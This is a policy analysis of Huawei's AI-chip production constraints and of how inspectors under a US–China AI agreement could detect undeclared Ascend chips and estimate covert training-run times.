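The supply of dies was the main limit while SMIC was learning to make them, and the stockpile of TSMC-made dies eased the shortage in 2024 and 2025. By late 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had become the tighter limit, and it will probably remain so through 2027. Even if SMIC doubled its yield in that period, Huawei would gain few extra HBM-based chips. A new source of HBM would increase output almost immediately, because Huawei needs only a small share of SMIC's capacity for the dies.

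Epoch AI expects the main constraint to start shifting by 2028 from the supply of HBM to the weaker performance of each Ascend. It bases this on an analysis that splits Nvidia's lead into two parts and counts only Ascends with Chinese HBM.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Nvidia's advantage in total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

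Even in 2028, Nvidia's advantage in HBM is slightly larger than its advantage in computing power per GB. The latter grows because Nvidia keeps adding computing power faster than memory, while Huawei plans to increase both at the same rate. The 950DT has 144 GB for about 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP8, and the 960DT reportedly has 288 GB for 2,000. A given supply of HBM therefore provides the same total computing power whichever of these chips Huawei makes. A 950DT with the same speed but only 96 GB has 50% more computing power per GB. Huawei could reduce the memory per chip further, but it would then need more dies for the same amount of HBM.

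For a fixed compute threshold, the total in H100e matters more than the ratio to Nvidia. Weaker chips lower that total only if Huawei can't make enough extra chips to compensate, and until at least 2028 HBM supply limits how many it can add, except for models like the 950PR that don't use HBM. An inspector who wants early warning of a jump in China's training capacity should therefore watch CXMT's HBM yields and the output of non-HBM Ascends more closely than SMIC's yields. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, SMIC's wafers and Huawei's packaging could again be the tighter limit by 2030.

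## How many Chinese-made chips could go undeclared, and how soon they would be found

An agreement to limit AI training would probably begin with each state declaring its AI chips. Inspectors would then look for any it had left out. For Nvidia chips, they could compare the declaration with the company's sales records. For Ascend chips, the maker and the buyer are usually both Chinese companies, so inspectors would need other evidence.

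### The Plan A estimate

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, and each checks how the other uses its chips. It estimates that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides act competently. One reader of the plan's supplement on covert projects put the median at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which does not account for the chance that the US finds the chips later.

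One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, in a world that has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The table uses that total to convert the estimate into Ascend 910Cs. It also compares each amount with Huawei's likely output from 2025 to 2028, which is roughly 2.9 million H100e based on the sum of estimates from Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI.

| Hidden compute (H100e) | Share of world total | Number of 910Cs | Share of Huawei's output, 2025–2028 |
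|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 250,000 | 7% |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 630,000 | 17% |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1.9 million | 52% |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3.6 million | 96% |

Diverting the median number of chips would take half of everything Huawei makes in four years, and diverting the number at the top of the range would take nearly all of it. A diversion that large would almost certainly have to include foreign chips. A state using only Chinese-made chips would more plausibly hide a few hundred thousand H100e, near the bottom of the range. It could hide more if the deal came later, or if Huawei made many more chips with slower memory, which the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 leave out.

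Even a strict verification standard would let that much compute go unverified. A reader quotes the plan as aiming for "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified". The remaining 0.1% of the scenario's total would be 200,000 H100e. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that states can declare. The other 1% would be 2 million H100e in smaller sites, where satellites are least useful.

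### What satellites can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, which it equates with 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only about 2,000 m². In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Sites below about 10 MW use the same kinds of cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings, which makes images of them much harder to interpret.

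The 10 MW figure is based on a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. It is therefore unclear how well the program would detect sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

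The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

Ascends need more power than H100s for the same computing, so they make a site easier to find as well as making a run longer. In a CloudMatrix 384, each 910C accounts for about 1.5 kW, so a 10 MW site could hold about 6,900 of them, or 5,400 H100e. With 950DTs at 1.6 kW each, it could hold only about 3,500 H100e. The 250,000 910Cs in the table's first row would draw about 370 MW, while H100s with the same total computing power would draw 200 MW by Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb.

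Inspectors could also look for undeclared data centres in electricity records, because a data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to examine one by one. For sites above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors would need the electricity company's cooperation, which a state breaking the agreement could prevent, but they could use satellites without anyone's permission.

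### Chips without a known owner

The number of untraceable chips gives a rough upper limit on hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which cover 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, company unknown | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, including small companies and unknowns | 3.36 million |

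They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Knowing a chip's owner does not reveal its location, however. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the chips to a company but only 15% to specific buildings. That project looked only for large sites, so a broader search would locate more chips.

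The limit also depends on production figures, which are unreliable for Ascends. Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips to 1 million, and the difference of 800,000 is almost as large as the limit. Someone without access to Chinese factories therefore could not tell whether a declaration had left out several hundred thousand Ascends.

### Foreign chips leave a trail

Foreign chips are faster than Ascends, but the sellers outside China have records of the sales. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that three Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips for over $16 billion. An inspector can learn from an order like that how many chips to look for and which companies to ask.

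Even smuggled chips leave evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000, a little under half the median. Governments may know of more than these public sources show.

Sales records can mislead if the buyer gives a false identity. Huawei ordered dies from TSMC through shell companies, so TSMC's records listed the orders under other companies' names.

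Intelligence agencies can sometimes find a site even when they have no sales records. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) reports a US official's claim that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar it from buying. According to the report, the US believes DeepSeek has a data centre full of them in Inner Mongolia but is unsure how the company got them. If the claim is right, the same methods might reveal a site full of Ascends. But while any Blackwells in China are suspicious, Ascends are legal and common there, so finding some would prove nothing until inspectors had checked them against a declaration.

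### Do TSMC and three memory makers control the supply?

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips than about finding old ones, because few companies can make new advanced chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic dies and dominates advanced packaging. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If those companies cooperated, inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site.

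This describes Nvidia's supply chain well, and Nvidia's output is more than 25 times Huawei's. But it describes Huawei's supply chain less accurately each year. SMIC makes the Ascend 950's compute dies without ASML's most advanced machines, and Epoch AI estimates that chips with memory from the three foreign companies account for only about 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026.

Foreign suppliers' records were a better guide to the number of Chinese chips when Huawei depended on stockpiled foreign HBM, as Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* described. Records of those purchases still help in counting the older chips, but the stockpile is running out. If CXMT succeeds in making HBM, later Ascend chips may contain no major part that a foreign company has counted.

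The argument about concentration still partly holds, because China also has few plants that can do this work. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex. They also note that, in the worst case, an agreement could halt production at any plant that inspectors cannot track. Inspectors would therefore know which SMIC and CXMT plants to visit. But all of those plants belong to the state under inspection, and inspectors could count the chips only if that state let them in.

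Few proposals address this directly. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking of chip production but only three include inspections of chip factories. An inspector tracking Nvidia chips might rely on TSMC's records instead of factory visits. Tracking Ascends without inspections would mean accepting China's own figures.

### Counting chips at the factory

SMIC's wafer records alone would leave a large error in inspectors' estimate of chip output, because they would also need to know the yield. Suppose SMIC used 35,000 wafers for Ascend 950s in a year, roughly what Huawei's planned output for 2026 requires. Reported yields from early 2025 imply that each wafer provides enough working dies for 27 to 41 chips, of which about three-quarters survive packaging.

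| | Low yield | High yield |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per wafer, before packaging | 27 | 41 |
| Finished chips from 35,000 wafers | 710,000 | 1.08 million |

Over one year's production, the difference is about 370,000 chips, or nearly 200,000 H100e, which is about the low end of the Plan A estimate. Inspectors therefore need to measure yield themselves or count finished chips as they leave the packaging plant.

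Inspectors could independently check the declared number of chips against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Every 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so if a memory maker delivered 8 million stacks and Huawei declared 700,000 chips, inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 2.4 million stacks. Some might have been lost in failed packages, which should be listed in the plant's scrap records.

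The check is weaker for the 950PR, which accounts for half the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast. If its memory is close to the type used in phones, as Epoch AI thinks, memory makers produce it in large quantities for many customers, and inspectors could learn little about AI chips from a shipment. They would have to rely more on dies and finished packages for this chip.

Company announcements can't replace such a count. Huawei announced a cluster with more than 520,000 950DTs for 2026, which Transformer found hard to reconcile with the supply of memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 that year, so an inspector who relied on the announcement would probably overestimate the number of chips by about 200,000.

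The hardest chips to count are those made before inspectors arrive. In the Plan A estimate, the diversion begins a year before the deal, so inspectors would have to reconstruct past production from wafer, memory and packaging records. SMIC's slow production could help a little. An Ascend takes about eight months to make, so about eight months of output would still be in the plants when inspections began. Inspectors could measure how many working chips this output yielded and compare that with the output China had declared for the previous year. A large mismatch would be a reason to look for missing chips, though yields also change over time.

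This problem would shrink under a working agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. Those chips would also wear out. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan suggests that most AI chips fail after about five years, and a covert project could not easily replace them.

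### MIRI's limit of 16 H100s

The number of chips that matters depends on where an agreement sets its limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has proposed some of the lowest limits. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set a limit on total training compute.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above |
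|---|---|
| MIRI (Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP |

MIRI's agreement would also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP and monitor training of 10²² FLOP or more. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. That threshold fits the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training, because 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach the limit in 16-bit arithmetic.

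A later version adds a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. For Chinese chips, this limit is much stricter than the original one.

| Chip | Chips needed to reach 16 H100e | Chips needed to reach 1,280 GB | H100e at the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Ascend 910B (fastest version) | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Ascend 910C | 21 | 10 | 8 |
| Ascend 950PR | 33 | 10 | 5 |
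| Ascend 950DT | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| Moore Threads MTT S5000 | 32 | 16 | 8 |

Ten 910Cs have 1,280 GB of memory in total but only about 8 H100e of computing power. Without the memory rule, a state could keep 20 of these chips unmonitored. One ordinary eight-chip server would stay within the memory limit, but two together would exceed it.

The memory rule also makes up for a weakness of the H100e measure, which rates the 950DT as slower than the 910C even though the 950DT can finish an FP8 run sooner. Under the memory rule, it takes almost the same number of either chip to reach the limit, nine 950DTs or ten 910Cs. The rule is less consistent across versions of the same chip. Huawei also sells 950DTs with 96 GB, and it takes 14 of those to reach the 1,280 GB limit.

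Satellite monitoring isn't enough to enforce limits this low. A 10 MW site could hold nearly 700 times as many 910Cs as the memory limit allows, and at 34% utilisation it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's agreement would depend mainly on production records and whistleblowers. If the ban were set at 10²⁷ FLOP, the same site would take about 17 years to reach it. A state would need a much larger site to finish in a reasonable time, and satellites would then be a useful check.

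### How soon inspectors would know

Published estimates deal more with whether inspectors would find a hidden project than with when. Shavit's snapshot scheme could reveal a forbidden run from the past few months, but only on chips that a state has declared, because inspectors can't check chips they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of site inspectors could find, but not how long it would take to find one.

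The AI Futures Project is fairly confident that a covert project would be detected in the long run. In its scenario, better technology, including reliable lie detectors, has made both governments very sure by 2040 that no such project exists. It is less sure about detection without these tools, but still thinks the US would very likely detect a covert project with 500,000 H100e.

Some critics think spying would be enough to expose a covert project. One, who favours dismantling advanced chip factories, puts the chance at over 70%. This critic also doubts that China or the US would attempt such a project, since any government willing to sign the deal would be afraid of AI itself. Another commenter replied that each side could still gain power by cheating, whatever the agreed limit.

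The critic did not specify what period the 70% chance covers, and the figure is little help without it. The table shows how much the period matters, assuming that discovery is equally likely in every month.

| If the 70% applies to | Found within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 5 years | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 10 years | 3% | 6% | 11% |

If the 70% chance of detection covers ten years, a six-month run has a 94% chance of finishing before anyone finds it. This assumes a constant rate of detection, which is crude because a project is probably easier to discover while it is moving chips and recruiting staff than in a quiet year of operation. Still, espionage could be very likely to expose a project eventually but unlikely to expose a single short run before it finishes.

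How quickly inspectors must find undeclared chips depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project with 500,000 H100e takes more than a decade to reach superintelligence (until about 2044, by one reader's interpretation), so inspectors have years to find it. It takes that long because the open projects have hundreds of times as much computing power and the plan limits the better methods it could copy. But the same chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days at 40% utilisation, so inspectors enforcing a fixed compute threshold would have to find them before the run began.

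The project's staff also concede that a small covert project becomes more dangerous under a stricter deal. Hiding 100,000 chips gives little advantage if others keep large numbers running legally, but it could put the owner ahead if everyone else has dismantled theirs.

### How soon anyone would act

After detection, governments would still need time to confirm the finding and agree on a response. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response to later work. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan has no actual decision procedures, although it describes in detail how governments would see each other's use of compute. Neither source estimates how many days confirmation and agreement would take.

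The plan relies on what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down. The critic who trusts espionage also thinks other states would very likely bomb a covert project once they found it. Another commenter is more doubtful, noting that preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme had serious advocates but never happened. This commenter thinks states mostly cheat in small, deniable ways that fall short of provoking retaliation.

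The standard of proof could cause the longest delay. The Plan A estimate counts chips that China could divert before the US had unambiguous evidence, so the US might suspect a violation long before that. For example, the report about DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia describes a belief about what is in a building, with no explanation of how the contents got there. An agreement could shorten the delay by letting inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such challenge inspections.

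Inspectors can also find evidence before training starts. Cooling equipment and power lines are visible while a site is under construction, and a mismatch in memory or packaging records can appear as soon as chips go missing. If the diversion begins a year before the deal, as Plan A assumes, evidence starts to build up at that point. If a run takes only weeks, these early signs are the ones inspectors are most likely to find in time.

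## How many more chips and days a covert run would need

To compare the chips directly, suppose each type is used for the same training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, at 30% utilisation and without interruptions. *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports 30% utilisation on Huawei's 910Bs, and 30% is also the bottom of the range that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs.

### Days on 100,000 chips

| Chip | Days at 16 bits | Days in FP8 |
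|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B (fastest version) | 96 | no FP8 |
| Ascend 910C | 49 | no FP8 |
| Ascend 950DT | 71 | 37 |
| Nvidia H100 | 39 | 19 |
| Nvidia B300 | 17 | 9 |
| Nvidia B200 | 15 | 8 |
| Ascend 960DT (due early 2027) | – | 19 |
| Ascend 970 (due 2028) | – | 10 |

(The FP8 column assumes that FP8 doubles the speed of the whole run on Nvidia's chips, and nearly does so on the 950DT. The last two rows use Huawei's announced targets. The slowest 910B with 64 GB of memory would need 123 days.)

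A training run takes almost twice as long on 950DTs as on H100s and nearly five times as long as on B200s, but the difference in days is modest. With 100,000 chips, using 950DTs adds 18 days compared with H100s and 30 days compared with B200s.

The result depends on how much FP8 speeds up training. In published tests, it made training 22–30% faster, far short of doubling the speed. With a 30% gain, the H100 would need 30 days and the 950DT 54. The older 910C would be Huawei's fastest chip for the job at 49 days, 19 more than the H100. So the choice of format affects which Ascend chip a state would prefer but has little effect on the extra time it needs.

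### How many Ascends replace 100,000 H100s

A state can also use more chips to keep the training time the same. The table shows how many of each chip would finish as quickly as 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

| Chip | All at 16 bits | FP8 adds 30% | FP8 doubles speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B (fastest version) | 247,000 | 322,000 | 495,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 127,000 | 165,000 | 254,000 |
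| Ascend 950DT | 181,000 | 181,000 | 191,000 |
| Ascend 960DT (planned) | – | – | 99,000 |
| Ascend 970 (planned) | – | – | 49,000 |

The 950DT's exchange rate hardly changes across the columns, because FP8 speeds it up about as much as it speeds up the H100. The rates for the two older chips double, because those chips stay at 16 bits while the H100 gets faster. An analyst who knows that a state has 910Cs, but not how well its rivals use FP8, could therefore be wrong about the exchange rate by up to a factor of two.

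Huawei makes enough chips to match 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and the match in the last column would take about 60% of a year's output of either chip. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s in FP8 would take 435,000 950DTs, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A government would probably find it harder to get the extra chips than the extra money. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the 950DTs would cost $8.7 billion and the B300s $4 billion.

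Electricity is the larger problem for a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. The 191,000 950DTs that could replace them would draw about 300 MW, and the 254,000 910Cs about 370 MW. A state that makes up for slow chips by using more of them keeps its run short but needs two to three times as much power. The paper suggests that inspectors could look for such loads on the public grid and among off-grid generators.

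### Adding the software gap

Equal utilisation is generous to Huawei. The next table keeps 100,000 chips and 10²⁶ FLOP but uses utilisation figures from actual Ascend projects.

| Utilisation | 910B | 910C | 950DT in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (Pangu Ultra, a dense model) | 56 days | 29 days | 22 days |
| 34% (Shenzhen team, after tuning) | 85 days | 43 days | 33 days |
| 30% (Pangu Ultra MoE, after tuning) | 96 days | 49 days | 37 days |
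| 19% (Pangu Ultra MoE, first setup) | 153 days | 79 days | 59 days |
| 12% (Shenzhen team, before tuning) | 248 days | 127 days | 96 days |

None of these projects used the 950DT, so its column only shows what would happen if that chip performed as well or as badly as the older ones.

People often assume higher utilisation for Nvidia chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assumed 50% utilisation in FP8 on B200s to estimate the cost of training various models. At 50% utilisation in FP8, 100,000 H100s would finish in 12 days. The tuned 910Cs would take 3.7 times as long, and the untuned ones 11 times as long.

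That comparison probably overstates Nvidia's advantage. It assumes the H100 reaches half its FP8 peak, which equals its entire 16-bit peak, and no chip reaches its full 16-bit peak in real training. A more cautious estimate starts from 40% utilisation at 16 bits, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and adds the 30% gain measured with FP8 in tests. On that estimate, the H100s need 22 days and the tuned 910Cs about twice as long. If a state has engineers as good as the Shenzhen team, a factor of two is a reasonable central estimate for the 910C against the H100. Poor software could raise that factor to five or six.

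The speed of Nvidia's chips also depends on software. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia GB300 system generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. The test did not cover training, but it is a reason to be cautious about any single utilisation figure for a type of chip.

Preparation adds time. Published cases range from about six weeks, for the Shenzhen team's first training of an existing model, to about two years, between DeepSeek's failed attempt on Ascend and its planned next one. If a state with 100,000 910Cs began preparing only after deciding to cheat, and then reached 34%, it would finish between 85 days and more than two years after that decision.

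A state might start training before its software is well tuned. Suppose it starts at 12% utilisation and its engineers reach 34% after 60 days. The run would finish after 83 days, compared with 103 if the chips had stood idle during the tuning. But the full cluster would run for 83 days instead of 43, so inspectors would have almost twice as long to notice its power demand.

### Why twice the chips do not halve the time

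All the figures so far assume that 100,000 chips work ten times as fast as 10,000. Real clusters fall short of that, because more chips mean more communication and more failures.

Pangu Ultra is still the best public example of how communication slows a run. Doubling its cluster would have made the run only 1.87 times as fast unless Huawei also enlarged each training step. Epoch AI notes that communication overhead grows once a run spreads over tens of thousands of chips, so the arithmetic units spend more time waiting for data.

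More encouragingly for Huawei, the simulator its engineers used to choose the Pangu Ultra MoE design was about equally accurate at both sizes they tested. The real training step took 12% longer than predicted on 128 chips, and 11% longer on about 6,000 chips with a far larger model. This suggests that a skilled team can predict the efficiency losses at 6,000 chips, and that few unexpected losses appeared as the number of chips grew. It doesn't show that communication added no time, because the simulator already allowed for the expected communication.

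Failures may be harder to manage, since twice as many chips fail twice as often and each failure can stop the whole run. Take the earlier illustration of a 10,000-chip cluster in which a fault occurs every five and a half hours and costs one hour of work. That cluster loses 18% of its time. With 20,000 chips, it loses 36%. Together with the communication loss from the Pangu Ultra example, doubling the chips would make the run only about 1.45 times as fast:

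| 910Cs at 34% utilisation | Days without losses | Days with losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 434 | 530 |
| 20,000 | 217 | 365 |

With the same fault rate per chip, a cluster would stop gaining speed at about 27,500 chips. Beyond that, each additional chip would add more time lost to restarts than it contributed in work. A 100,000-chip cluster would have a fault every 33 minutes and lose an hour to each, so it could never make progress. Its owner would need much more reliable parts or a much faster recovery. To hold the loss at 18% with the same parts, the time lost per fault would have to fall to six minutes.

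There are only two public estimates of this loss on Chinese chips. Moore Threads claims over 90% productive time, and Tech Buzz China assumes 40–75% for the 50,000 accelerators behind LongCat-2.0. At those rates, a 43-day run on 100,000 910Cs at 34% utilisation would take 48 days at best and 108 at worst.

LongCat-2.0 is also the largest reported training run on Chinese accelerators. According to RTTNews' *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026), Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperCluster can connect up to 256,000 cards. At 30% utilisation, that many cards would finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 days, but no one has published a training run on close to that many Ascends. Any training-time estimate for more than about 50,000 Chinese chips is an extrapolation, and an inspector should read it as the shortest plausible time.

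### Lower and higher thresholds

The length of a run depends far more on total FLOP than on the choice of chip, because the thresholds in published proposals differ by a factor of 1,000 and the chips in the first table by a factor of about 12.

| Total FLOP, on 100,000 chips at 30% | 910C | 950DT in FP8 | H100 in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 12 hours | 9 hours | 5 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 4.9 days | 3.7 days | 1.9 days |
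| 10²⁶ | 49 days | 37 days | 19 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 247 days | 187 days | 97 days |
| 10²⁷ | 495 days | 373 days | 195 days |

The first row is the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. They chose it knowing that many near-frontier models were trained with only slightly more compute. For example, they estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100,000 910Cs could perform in two days.

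The run in the fourth row is roughly the size of those used to train the largest models of 2025. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as about 500 times the most compute-intensive model to date, which puts that model at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The slower chips start to matter at this scale. With 100,000 chips, a state would need about three months more with 950DTs than with H100s, and five months more with 910Cs. The 910C run would take close to 8.6 months, which Epoch AI estimates is the longest run worthwhile for a company.

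A run to a low FLOP threshold can still take years if the limit on chips is also low. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would need over three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in FP8 at 30% utilisation. Under the later memory limit, a state could keep only ten unmonitored 910Cs, which would need more than 13 years to reach the same total. A violator would have to exceed the chip limit many times over to finish in a useful time, and inspectors would be checking the chip limit more than the FLOP limit.

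### Small and large fleets

The next table again assumes 10²⁶ FLOP and 30% utilisation, but varies the number of chips. The last column shows the extra time a run takes on Ascends compared with the same number of H100s in FP8.

| Fleet | Days | Days on as many H100s | Extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,900 910Cs (a 10 MW site) | 717 | 283 | 434 |
| 24,000 950DTs (a tenth of those made with Chinese memory in 2026) | 155 | 81 | 74 |
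| 160,000 950DTs (DeepSeek's planned site) | 23 | 12 | 11 |
| 250,000 910Cs (low end of the Plan A estimate) | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 630,000 910Cs (500,000 H100e) | 8 | 3 | 5 |

A slower chip multiplies the length of a run by a fixed factor, so it adds the most days to runs that are already long. It adds more than a year for the smallest fleet and less than a week for the largest.

The length of the run depends on the type of chip as well as the H100e total. If the 500,000 H100e in the last row were 950DTs instead of 910Cs, the run would take four days in FP8 instead of eight days.

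Existing stocks are large enough for a fairly quick run. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of Huawei's 910C systems by September 2026, over three times the number Huawei gave a year earlier. If each is a full CloudMatrix 384, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. A tenth of those chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 129 days.

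Epoch AI thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly acquired chips to a run already under way. If the owner of 24,000 950DTs doubled the fleet after 60 days, the run would take 108 days instead of 155. Inspectors who estimate the finishing date from the number of chips at the start could therefore be too late.

All of this assumes that the state uses only Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100e. If a tenth of the smuggled chips were in one place and used for training in FP8, they could finish 10²⁶ FLOP in about 30 days. A modest number of smuggled Nvidia chips could therefore be more useful to a small covert project than a tenth of a year's production of 950DTs with Chinese memory.

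### When slower chips change the outcome

Slower chips help inspectors only if they keep a covert run from finishing before inspectors can find it and governments can stop it. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long finding and stopping a run would take, so the table gives the number of chips needed to complete 10²⁶ FLOP by several possible deadlines.

| Time from start of run to its forced end | H100s in FP8 | 950DTs in FP8 | 910Cs |
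|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 65,000 | 124,000 | 165,000 |
| 90 days | 22,000 | 41,000 | 55,000 |
| 180 days | 11,000 | 21,000 | 27,000 |
| 365 days | 5,300 | 10,200 | 13,600 |

Suppose detection and response take 90 days. A state with 30,000 chips would finish in time with H100s but not with 950DTs or 910Cs. With 15,000 chips it would fail even with H100s, and with 60,000 it would succeed even with 910Cs. Having 950DTs instead of H100s changes the outcome only for a state with between 22,000 and 41,000 chips. The top of that range is always slightly less than twice the bottom, however long detection and response take.

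Better Nvidia software or more failures in Ascend runs would widen the range. If Ascend runs took six times as long as H100 runs, the range for a 90-day deadline would be 22,000 to 130,000 chips, which still excludes very large fleets.

The number of chips needed rises in proportion to the threshold, so slow chips offer real protection only when the threshold is high. At 10²⁷ FLOP and 90 days, a run would need 217,000 to 415,000 950DTs, or up to 550,000 910Cs. A fleet of 250,000 910Cs, near the bottom of the Plan A estimate, would miss that deadline, while the same number of H100s would meet it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a run would need only 217 to 415 950DTs, so any hidden data centre of moderate size would finish in time.

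Weaker chips also reduce how much training a site could hide from satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten call the FLOP threshold at which an enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". For satellites, it depends on how much training a site of about 10 MW could do unnoticed. With 10,000 H100s in FP8, such a site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 195 days. With the 6,900 910Cs that the same power could run, it would need nearly two years, and with 950DTs about 600 days. In one year, the H100 site could do 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the 910C site only 5 × 10²⁵. If a state had only Ascends, satellite monitoring could therefore enforce a threshold about a quarter as high.

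One critic of Plan A put the chance of exposure at 70%. If that estimate covers two years and the risk is constant, a run on 24,000 950DTs, the table's second fleet, has a 23% chance of being discovered before it finishes, compared with 13% for a run on the same number of H100s. With 160,000 chips, the chances are 4% and 2%. But the risk probably differs between fleets. A site with 160,000 950DTs would draw about 250 MW, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding it during construction.

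Other estimates provide little information about timing. *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project expects investigators to track down 98.5% of existing chips, but the estimate doesn't include a date by which they would do so. In the scenario's world of 200 million H100e, the other 1.5% would be 3 million. If one state somehow controlled them all, it could do 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than a day. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's staff describe "substantial uncertainty" in their modelling of covert projects and say that team members had different intuitions.

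Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement which leaves AI chips in existence may allow too short a breakout time, the time a state needs to build a dangerous system after it decides to break the rules. If countries had decommissioned their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer to keep the chips for permitted uses, and expect that strong verification and the political will to enforce it will be enough. Replacing H100s with 950DTs would delay a violator far less than decommissioning would, adding 74 days for a fleet of 24,000 chips and 11 days for one of 160,000.

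### A wider gap but a shorter run

A covert run on Huawei's chips can get faster even as Huawei falls further behind Nvidia. The table compares runs on 100,000 of each company's chips, again for 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation. The Rubin figures use an assumed FP8 speed of between a third and a half of the chip's FP4 speed.

| | Late 2025 | Late 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chip | 910C | 950DT | 960DT |
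| Days | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Nvidia's chip | B300 | Rubin | Rubin |
| Days | 9 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
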